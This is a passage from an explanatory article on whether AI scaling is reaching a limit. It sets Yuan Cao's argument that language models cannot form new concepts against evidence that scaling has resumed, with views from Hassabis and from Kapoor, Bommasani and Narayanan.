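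Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, comes closest to making the ceiling argument. He compares a language model to a net that becomes denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. He argues that because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, it can recombine what it has stored but cannot form truly new concepts. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with a symbolic system whose explicit concepts can change during use. Designing such a system requires a theory of how thinking works.

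Cao's evidence is thin so far. The company reports that its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet based on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's staff gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced something similar, and scientists had been publishing such designs for decades. The mathematical results of 2026 also count against his view. Even if they only recombined known techniques, the limit he describes would be well above what any one person can do.

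### Why others expect it to continue

Reports that scaling had ended also circulated in 2024 and 2025, and later events suggest treating such reports with caution. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued in 2025 that this was a pause with two temporary causes. OpenAI lacked chips, since a training run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of its supply for three months, and reinforcement learning offered similar gains for much less money. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, as would be expected if the pause was temporary, although new methods may have contributed as much as new chips.

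Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Gains from scaling could also continue on some tasks and stall on others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also expect that how soon AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

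Developers could narrow that gap by finding reliable ways to score open-ended work. This would take knowledge of law, medicine or management, but not a theory of intelligence.
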